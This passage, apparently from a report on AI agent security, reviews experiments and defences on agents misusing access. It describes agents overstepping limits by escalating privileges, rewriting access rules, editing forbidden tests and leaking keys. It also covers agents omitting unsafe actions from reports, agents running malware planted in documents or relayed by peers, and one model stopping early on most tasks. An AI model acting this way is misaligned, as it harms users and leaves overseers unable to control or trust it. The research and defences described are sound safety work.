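Unlike public incidents, controlled experiments can show how often agents misuse their access. Researchers write the task, choose the agent's permissions and record every call, so they can count the actions the task didn't need. They can also change one condition at a time, such as who sends a request.

### How researchers measure task drift

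An agent that opens every salary record to find one department's total can still report the right total. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. Researchers have to decide which actions count as drift.

Some researchers give the agent several tools that can each do the whole job but carry different amounts of authority, so using anything other than the tool with the least authority is unnecessary. Others forbid one action, such as editing a particular file, and then inspect the log and the file. Both methods give fairly objective counts, but only of the kinds of overreach the researchers planned for. Researchers see a wider range of behaviour when they give an agent free use of a computer, but they then need a judge, usually another language model, to decide which actions were unsafe.

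All of these methods measure only what the agent did, so they miss actions it could have taken but didn't. If Alice's agent has permission to delete customer records and deletes none in 100 trials, it still has that permission afterwards. Zhou and Zhang want tests to report both the agent's behaviour and the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

### Stronger tools after a temporary error

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 invented tasks. Each task comes with six simulated tools, any of which can finish it alone. Three are ordinary, and three have more authority than the task needs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record an employee's new manager. The agent can make the change through the normal personnel system, which checks and logs it. It can also write directly to the database, or use master credentials to change every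 company directory at once.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error that has nothing to do with permissions, and a second call works. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count it as overreach when the agent uses a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest at 2.6%.

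Most of the overreach followed an error. GPT-5.2 overreached in 53 scenarios. It chose a stronger tool first in five of them, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark in October on eight models. They also tested the small models with no tool errors. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 6.1% and 87.7%.

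The rerun also exposed a weakness in the original measure. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, the benchmark stops counting stronger tools as overreach, even though any of the ordinary ones would work on a second try. Counting every use of a stronger tool changes the picture for several models:

| Model | Stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones | Stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
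|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |

Kimi K2.5 looks restrained in the first column but reckless in the second, which is closer to what a company would care about. An employee who got three error messages might conclude that the personnel system was down, but most would wait or ask somebody before using master credentials.

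Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It often wrote that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. This kept its use of access low, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, by far the lowest share.

The overreach rates for individual models are not very stable. Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original test and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The five large models ranked in the same order both times.

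### When the permitted route is closed

In those tests, a permitted tool always works eventually. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) often left agents without a permitted tool that worked. They gave agents a working computer and simulated seven ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a web page that returns an error and a file the agent isn't permitted to read. Nobody attacked the agents. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and included Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and, in a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.8.

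Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same judging method found only one such action.

Two of the faults concern permissions. In the first, the user asks for a summary of a file that the agent's account can't read, on a machine that lets the agent act as administrator without a password. In the second, the user asks for a file that only an administrator can open. GPT-5 encountered each fault 72 times in total across four agent programs. Jha and colleagues recorded 22 cases of the agent raising its own privileges with the first fault and 44 with the second. It also changed the access rules themselves in 13 cases, ten of them under the Magentic-One program.

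One run shows how an agent can use access it finds while working. The agent lacked permission to open a file, so it searched the machine and learned from a log of administrator commands that it had administrator rights too. It then printed all the environment variables, which included the secret value the user wanted and the researchers' OpenAI API key. The agent returned the secret without opening the file.

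A user who asks for a protected file may well want the agent to use administrator rights, so in some of the 44 cases the agent may have been obeying the user. The 64.9% depends on the mix of faults. The missing web page accounts for 480 of GPT-5's 912 runs with a fault, and when the page was missing, agents mostly probed the site for other files or contacted outsiders, which requires no special permission. A second judging model agreed with the first 82% of the time on whether a run was unsafe.

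Five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more common with each more capable GPT model, including searching outside the task's files and working around blocked access. In the tool-choice test, by contrast, the small Qwen models were among the worst. The two tests may measure different things, since getting around a block takes skill that a small model may lack, while picking the weaker tool from a list takes restraint.

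### A forbidden file, a bad example and a forged permission

The agents in that study had to work out for themselves where to stop. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave newer models an explicit rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were each told to repair faults in seven software projects without editing the tests. Every project included a test that no correct repair could pass, but the agent could stop, refuse or ask a person for help.

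Zhang then varied what else the agent learned. In some runs it read that another agent had edited the forbidden test, and that this agent had or hadn't suffered any penalty. In others it read a false message saying that somebody in authority had permitted the edit. Adding up the valid runs across three combinations of instructions and tools gives:

| What the agent learned | Runs | Runs with a forbidden edit |
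|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent had edited the test | 104 | 0 |
| A forged message permitted the edit | 52 | 3 |

In 74 of the 104 runs with a bad example, the instructions warned that an action is not permitted just because other agents do it. The other 30 runs had no such warning, and the agents still left the tests alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both in the seven runs where it had a forged permission, strict instructions and free use of the command line. It made none in seven runs with more awkward editing tools, though those tools could still have changed the file. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the other edit and undid it on its next turn, so a check of only the final files would have missed it.

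The samples are small, and zero edits in 104 runs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3% even if the runs were independent. The contrast with Jha and colleagues' results suggests that a clear rule and an accepted way to stop both help, but the models and tasks also differ.

### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (July 2025) gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to make them run malware. The instruction came from a user, from hidden text in a document or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models (94.4%) ran the malware at least once when the instruction came from a user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not run the malware when the instruction came from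 a document, but ran the same command when another agent gave it.

These are percentages of models, not of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in up to 18 tries (six wordings, with up to three runs each). If the attack worked on a model one time in ten, the model would still have about an 85% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 tries (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85).

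The conditions also differed in more than the sender. The text from the user or the document contained heavy pressure and orders to ignore what the model knew, which are warning signs in themselves. The first agent passed on only the command, and the second agent's whole job was to carry out what the first one sent. The second agent may have trusted its peer, or it may never have seen the suspicious text.

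Whether the receiving agents ran the malware also depended on the available tool. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. None of the receiving agents ran the malware with that tool, but all three did with one that could also start other programs.

### Separating the sender from the wording

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate these influences. They wrote 30 harmful requests and a version of each in routine business language. A request to print a payment service's secret key, for example, became a request to validate the credential. A planning agent turned requests into steps, and a second agent, the executor, received either the request or the steps. Each figure below is the share of 90 replies that a judging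 model counted as compliant:

| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Request in business language | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's steps for that request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Planner's steps, described as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

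Business language raised compliance for all four models. When Liu and colleagues added 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks, the effect disappeared for Claude but held for the other three. Telling the models that a planner had approved the work had no consistent effect. It raised compliance by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude.

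A planner could also stop the harm by refusing. GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. The 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% for direct requests, but the planner may have passed on the milder requests, which GPT-4o-mini would have been more likely to accept anyway.

These models are small and had no tools. Liu and colleagues counted a detailed description of how to do something harmful as compliance, so the results measure willingness. The judging model also applied that label more often than two others did, by 13 to 28 points, although the order of the conditions stayed the same.

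Two other experiments had different results on whether the sender matters. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave one agent a higher status than the other and found that lower-status agents complied more often with unsafe requests. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models acted on a planted request at similar rates whoever the message named as its sender. The rate was 40.3% of runs when the named sender was a relative or housemate. A role that shapes a whole conversation may affect a model more than a name in one message.

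### Requests from people who don't own the agent

If agents pay little attention to who sends a request, people can exploit this without a second agent. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people other than the owner asked agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private email. Some had no connection with the laboratory, and the owner had never mentioned them to the agents. The agents carried out most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only obviously suspicious requests, such as one for their configuration files.

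These agents were confused deputies, like the one that let Fernhill's warehouse trainee get orders. As a case study, *Agents of Chaos* shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with other agents.

### When another agent objects

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 27,826 valid runs. A coordinating agent divided a task among up to four subagents. One subagent had a risky goal, such as following instructions planted in a web page, and the others served the user. The coordinator couldn't change any files, but it decided whose advice to take and which subagent could act.

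When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the coordinator still took the risky subagent's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent program, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Such contradictions were fairly rare. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after being contradicted.

Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When the coordinator had to consult all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%. If the coordinator corrected course before the first action, risk still spread through the task in 13.4% of cases, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

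The labels on the subagents seemed to affect which ones the coordinator asked. The coordinator obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels gave each subagent's true model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. But in the paper's examples, the models behind the subagents change along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Verifying the subagents' identities could expose a false label, but it would not detect bad advice.

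Newer models therefore still act on unsafe advice from other agents. It is less clear whether they would refuse the same request from a user, because neither Mao and colleagues nor Zhang repeated Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison of requests from users, documents and peer agents.

### How the experiments compare with real incidents

Some of the experiments reproduce failures from the field. Jha and colleagues found 13 cases in which agents changed access rules, which makes the story of the chief executive's agent that rewrote a security policy easier to believe. Their agents also persisted after errors, like the OpenAI agent that got around repeated blocks on the Medicare portal. The agents left half of their unsafe actions out of their reports, which fits the suspicion that companies miss many cases.

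One of their trial runs caused a minor incident. An agent couldn't find a file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's GitHub projects and read every text file there. One file was an AI safety test that included requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prompted Zhang's experiment. According to public investigations Zhang cites, agents in that incident passed techniques to one another after ordinary routes had failed. In the experiment, by contrast, the example of another agent led to no forbidden edits. Agents may be less tempted to break a rule when they learn that a peer broke it than when they receive a working method for breaking it.

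Other experimental results have no clear counterpart in the published cases. In the accounts of the Drift, Meta and Medicare incidents, no agent persuades another to run malware or gains control through a false label. In the Slack case, one agent acted on another's report of a fault, but there is no sign that the report was false. Conversely, Summer Yue blamed her agent's deletions on a lost instruction, but none of these experiments removes an instruction partway through the work.

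Attacks may also be easier in these tests than in practice. Mao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the task and can alter one subagent's instructions or label. Lupinacci and colleagues placed the malicious text where the agent was likely to retrieve it. A real attacker might have to guess the task and where the agent will look, but could also try more than 18 times. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, so the exact rates are somewhat dated.

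Permissions and errors matter even more when applying the results. In the tool-choice test, half of the agent's tools were too powerful and every ordinary tool failed at first. Suppose Fernhill's agents did 1,000 tasks a day with a similar choice of tools, and such errors occurred in 2% of them. After these errors, the agents would unnecessarily use a stronger tool about three times a day at GPT-5.2's rate of 16.0%, and about 17 times at Kimi K2.5's rate of 87.3%. If the agents had no stronger tools, the number would be zero with either model.

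## How well the proposed fixes have been tested

Taking powerful tools away from an agent protects a company however the model behaves, but it also stops any task that needs those tools. A useful test of a fix therefore measures failed tasks, delays and requests for human approval as well as prevented misuse. Researchers have run such tests mostly on fixes for task drift, and have published much less on agent registries and checks between agents.

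### Registries with a named sponsor

The usual remedy for unknown and unowned agents is a directory that records a human sponsor for each one, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) argues that companies are introducing agents faster than they adapt their identity systems, which is a reason to want such a directory but doesn't show that one works.

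Neither Ganesan's review of such products nor Zhou and Zhang's survey of access-control research reports an independent test of any of the products. The closest evidence is the link, found in a survey of companies, between naming an owner for each agent and being able to cut off an agent's access in one step. That link may only show that careful companies do both.

Fernhill's IT staff could test the registry without much difficulty. They could create 20 agents, some with Microsoft's own tools, some on another cloud platform and some as scripts with a copied API key, and count how many the registry listed a week later. They would then close a sponsor's account and check which of the agents' credentials still worked. The registry would probably list the agents made with Microsoft's tools and miss many of the others, because a developer can copy a key into a script without registering anything.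 It would also miss Chloe's warehouse agent.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

The simplest remedy for keys that never expire is a short-lived credential. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a version for websites. A user asks an authorization service to create a key for one of her agents and says how far she trusts that agent. The agent can collect the key only once. In their example, an agent with high trust can work for two hours before it has to log in again, one with moderate trust for an hour, and one with low trust for five minutes.

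Kim and Kim tested whether the system behaved as they intended, but not how many thefts it would prevent. Five minutes is also long enough for a misled agent to email a customer list.

Another approach is a broker, a separate program that holds the credential and makes calls for the agent. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a broker that forwards a call only if the user has granted the necessary permission. The agent never sees the credential, so planted text cannot make the agent reveal it. But the broker still has to store the credential. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) notes that common software vaults load the raw key into a server's memory when a program needs it, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the key.

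Secure hardware closes this gap because the key never leaves the chip. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and an end date. The software around the model, not the model, reads each service's address from the live connection, so an agent lured to a fake site has no key that works there. Ganesan hasn't built the system, but he expects that it would have blocked three of his five incidents and contained the other two.

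Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei hardware security laboratory, built and tested a hardware key store. Their agents used it to sign documents, and the researchers planted instructions to sign a different document or reveal the key. When the key was in an ordinary file, the agents revealed it in 8 of 36 trials. The hardware left no key file for them to read. But with the hardware alone, the agents still signed the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials. The chip signed whatever arrived through a valid session, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

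The researchers therefore added checks in front of the chip. If the user already knows which document she wants signed, the system records its hash before the agent reads anything, and later refuses to sign any document with a different hash. If she cannot name the document in advance, the system asks a person. A language model also judges whether each request fits the user's instruction. The results depended heavily on which check was doing the work:

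| Check in use | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| All checks, with the hash recorded in advance | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Human approval, with no hash recorded | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Model's judgement alone, substitute named `appendix_b.txt` | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Model's judgement alone, substitute named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

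The hash comparison is reliable because a different document has a different hash. The model's judgement failed once the attacker chose a believable file name. In the human approval test, nobody answered the requests and the system treated silence as a refusal, so the zero in that row does not measure how well a person would decide.

With the full set of checks running, the agents completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted, although the test software automatically approved requests that the system would have referred to a person. A signature took about 1.1 seconds with simulated hardware and 1.4 seconds with a real security chip, including the time the model took to judge the request. The model could judge fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting. These speeds are acceptable for contracts but too slow for an agent that makes five calls a second.

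### Matching permissions to the task

Alice's request to "write up last week's sales for the managers" states a goal, but to enforce it, software needs limits it can check, such as which operations, records and recipients the task covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies turning the goal into those limits as the main unsolved problem, and the token format as a minor one. Many developers also start without such limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

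The most direct approach is to have a language model compare the task with the tools the agent asks for. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, propose that the authorization server do this before it issues a token. For Alice's report it would work like this:

1. Alice's request goes through a trusted intermediary, which passes it to both the agent and the authorization server. The agent cannot change the server's copy.
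2. The agent decides that it needs `list_orders`, `find_contacts` and `send_mail`, and asks for access to them.
3. For each tool separately, the server gives a trusted language model Alice's request and the tool's name and description. The model answers whether the tool suits the task.
4. The server issues a token that covers only the approved tools and expires when the task is finished.

The model can wrongly reject a tool the agent needs or approve one it doesn't. Alice did not mention email addresses, so the model might reject `find_contacts`, and the agent would finish the report but be unable to send it. If the agent also asks for `export_customers`, whose description includes "sales contacts and purchase history", the model might approve it because of the word "sales", and the agent could then read the whole customer file.

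El Helou and colleagues tested the method on tasks they had generated with a language model and on an existing public collection called Toucan. Half of the requested tools suited the task and half did not. The last column below follows from the accuracy and precision they report:

| Tasks | Tools needed | Suitable tools approved | Unsuitable tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 1 | 99% | 7% |
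| Their own | 2 | 82% | 10% |
| Their own | 3 | 57% | 13% |
| Toucan | 1 | 100% | 19% |
| Toucan | 2 | 88% | 23% |
| Toucan | 3 | 86% | 22% |

Alice's report needs three tools, and a single refusal stops it. If the model approves each suitable tool 57% of the time and the decisions are independent, it approves all three in only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of tasks and fails in about 81%. This is close to the paper's false-negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks. The model approved more suitable tools on Toucan, where most tasks spell out the actions they need, but it also approved more unsuitable ones. The researchers picked the unsuitable tools at random, so these results don't measure how well the model rejects a tool that an attacker has chosen for its misleading description.

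Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope uses an optimisation program, rather than a model's judgement, to choose an agent's OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan, and the program finds the smallest set of scopes that covers every call in it, treating a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. If Alice's plan includes sending one email, the program would choose a scope that only sends mail over one that also reads and deletes it. When the researchers asked language models to choose instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. The program also found six real connectors with more access than they needed.

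MiniScope makes requests take 1% to 7% longer. Its evaluation covers the size of the permission set, the delay and the burden on users, but not attacks. If the agent submits an intrusive plan, the smallest permission set for that plan can be more than the task needs. There may also be no single smallest set, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says the MiniScope paper does not discuss this possibility. Once Alice has approved a scope for sending mail, MiniScope does not stop a misled agent from sending more mail under it.

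### Progent's rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the inputs of each call as well as the choice of tool. A language model reads Alice's request and writes a policy before the agent has seen any outside text. It might contain these rules:

```
allow list_orders    when period = "last week"
allow find_contacts  when list = "managers"
allow send_mail
```

Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. When `find_contacts` returns the managers' address, the model proposes a new policy in which `send_mail` works only for that address. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then confirms that the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, so Progent applies the change automatically.

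Suppose the agent then reads a customer's note with an instruction to copy the report to an outside address, and the model proposes a rule allowing that address as a result. The solver finds that the new rule would allow a call that the current policy blocks, so Progent treats the change as an expansion, which takes effect only with approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is automatic only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

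Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Progent also helped with models that were already harder to mislead, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

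In the main test, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% rate is therefore due to the model usually writing sensible rules, even after reading planted text, and not to the solver's guarantee. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings, and a human reviewer brought it to zero.

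*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because an attacker's text can lead it to relax its own policy. The solver now detects such a change, but somebody still has to refuse it. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB have a similar cause, since most used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two kinds apart without knowing which tools to trust.

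Progent also cannot prevent misuse of the calls it permits. For example, a customer's note could cause an agent to put a false refund figure in a report. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their aims.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further, proposing to treat the task itself as the authorization. Its example is a request to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express that limit because the amount depends on the balance. The permission would cover only that transfer and end afterwards.

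### Checks between agents

SAGA, a protocol for contact between agents, separates permission to contact an agent from permission to make a particular request. Each agent registers in advance. Two agents use a one-time key to set up a session, and the calling agent gets a token with an expiry time and a limit on the number of requests.

Sambrook and Sovio built their own version of SAGA's session layer and attacked it in four ways, 20 times each. They reused an old key, altered a token, tried to replace the user's recorded instruction and exceeded the request limit. All 80 attempts failed, and the checks took less than five milliseconds on average. The results are good evidence that an outsider could not easily take over a session in their version. They do not show what would happen if an agent with a valid session asked for the wrong thing.

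According to Zhou and Zhang, when one agent delegates a subtask to a second agent, the CAPMAS system uses a language model to select the permissions that fit the subtask and a macaroon to prevent the second agent from widening them. The macaroon cannot correct a bad selection. If the selection is no better than in El Helou and colleagues' tests, the second agent would often get too little access to finish its work, and sometimes too much.

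VERA handles cancelled delegations by keeping a map of who delegated to whom and letting a shared agent continue if at least one valid path still leads to it. The result is correct only if the map is complete. Zhou and Zhang describe how CAPMAS and VERA work but give no test results for either.

Narrowing each permission may not be enough, because two harmless actions can be harmful together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore adds forbidden combinations to each grant. A grant S lists permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, along with forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the two grants combine as

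S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent calls another, it can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. Suppose Alice forbids the budgeting agent from both reading pay records and sending outside mail in the same job. Any agent it calls inherits that rule and cannot remove it. But someone has to anticipate the dangerous combination, and the rule works only if the software classifies each tool correctly. Zhou and Zhang add that the method's guarantee holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time.

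Any system that narrows permissions also needs a way to determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for "October" and "September or October", but harder for "read all orders without names" and "read one customer's full file". Ibrahim and Li say that each field needs its own ordering of permissions, so Fernhill would have to define one for payroll and another for sales.

In two newer systems, the delegating agent decides what access to give its helpers. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a coding agent's software sets an upper limit on access for the whole task before the agent reads any project files. The agent then proposes a grant for each helper, which must fit within that limit. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to propose narrower grants. In its case study, a main agent working on a boundary dispute delegates to an image analyst, a survey analyst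 and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each helper fewer tools and files than the untrained one did, and the agents still completed the task. One case cannot show how often narrower grants would make a task fail.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a group made up of a coordinator and six specialist agents. It stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But Progent treated the whole group as one agent and checked only its calls to outside tools, so the test shows that a company can limit the damage a group does to outside systems, not that the agents can verify one another.

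### NIST's case for existing standards

The most prominent argument that companies already have most of what they need comes from NIST. In their 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo describe five practices that have caused trouble for decades and that agents are now bringing back:

- **Sharing credentials.** People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can prove afterwards who acted. Agents should have their own identities, tied to the user or system that runs them. SPIFFE and OAuth already support this inside companies.
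- **Static, long-lived keys.** Companies should use short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, restricted to one service, and DPoP where theft is a concern.
- **Broad access.** Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can describe a permission in more detail than a scope can. Transaction Tokens can carry the limits from one service to the next.
- **Running agents under local user accounts.** An agent on an employee's laptop can do whatever the employee can. Companies should run it inside a restricted environment, such as a container with access to only a few files.
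- **Relying on human approval.** Users who see too many requests stop reading them.

NIST says that the standards will have to evolve, and that a shop or bank often cannot tell a customer's agent from the customer. It notes that standards for human approval may not exist at all. It still argues that a company that ignores the available standards will recreate old weaknesses on a larger scale. The evidence on leaked keys and shared accounts supports that claim well.

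Commenters on the post mostly agreed with it but thought it left something out. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that the work can drift from what the user intended even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. Some commenters were promoting their own products, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

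Part of the objection arises because permissions are usually coarse. If a permission names the recipient, sending the report to an outsider exceeds the agent's access, and Progent's results show that software can enforce such limits. The objection still holds for the false refund figure, because a permission to read orders and email managers can't specify that the summary must be honest.

IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a standards proposal drafted in July, makes the same distinction. It would tie tokens to an approved task and prevent new ones from being issued when somebody cancels the task. The draft states that these controls do not evaluate individual actions, and that an agent with consequential powers needs a second layer that does, which it leaves to a separate specification.

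NIST's own practical work is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project that began with the concept paper on agent identity. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has published a summary of the comments on the paper, opened an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting deadlines. It has yet to decide on a demonstration, and the page says the feedback will help it do so. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper's title has "AI", but the project's subject is the same.

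### How much human approval can carry

Several of these systems refer a decision to a person when the software cannot make it, so their protection depends on how well people answer. Progent does this for expansions, MiniScope for new scopes, and Sambrook and Sovio's key store for documents that nobody named in advance. Ganesan's design would send high-risk actions to the user's phone.

NIST compares the danger of careless approval to a known login attack, in which attackers who have a password send the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for access can train its user to approve requests without checking them, even with no attacker involved. Each careless approval also creates a record that the user agreed, which makes it harder to establish responsibility later. An agent may also use such a request to ask for a password,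 and could then impersonate the user.

The tests provide little evidence on this because none of the main results comes from ordinary people at work. Shi and colleagues' reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, probably more carefully than Alice would when busy. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that 18% to 60% of cases needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. If that rate applied to each request and Alice made 20 requests a day, she would see about 4 to 12 prompts a day. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, but one task can involve many changes, so it could still produce many prompts.

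Several proposals would reduce how often users are asked for approval. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned series of actions once. Zhou and Zhang suggest that software reuse an approval while its conditions still hold and combine related requests into one. Sambrook and Sovio record a hash in advance, which removes the prompt altogether when the user knows exactly what she wants. Each of these moves the decision earlier, when the user has more time but knows less about what the agent will find. Ganesan says that only user studies can establish whether people read such prompts carefully.

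### Counting what an agent could still do

An attack rate of 1.0% describes only what agents did in a test. Zhou and Zhang also want to count the unauthorised effects that remained possible. This excess consists of every effect that the controls permit but the user did not approve. A perfect control leaves no excess, however the model behaves.

The two measures can give conflicting results. In the AgentDojo test, Progent always allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered harmless, so an agent could read far more than its task required without affecting the attack rate. El Helou and colleagues came closer to measuring excess access, because they counted every unsuitable tool their matcher approved as an error, whether or not an agent would have used it. This is partly why their method looks worse than Progent, so the headline figures are not a fair basis for ranking the two.

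An agent also has excess access when it keeps a permission longer than it needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and keeping an agent's access small over its lifetime. Alice's agent may need the managers' addresses for ten seconds on Monday morning. If it keeps that access until Friday, it has held a permission it did not need for most of the week, even though every call it made was correctly authorized.

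Zhou and Zhang also want tests to record legitimate plans that the controls reject, interruptions to the user and added delay. They propose test environments in which permissions, helpers and services change partway through a task. For Alice's report, the tester could withdraw her approval after the agent has read the orders but before it sends the email, then check whether the managers still receive the email.
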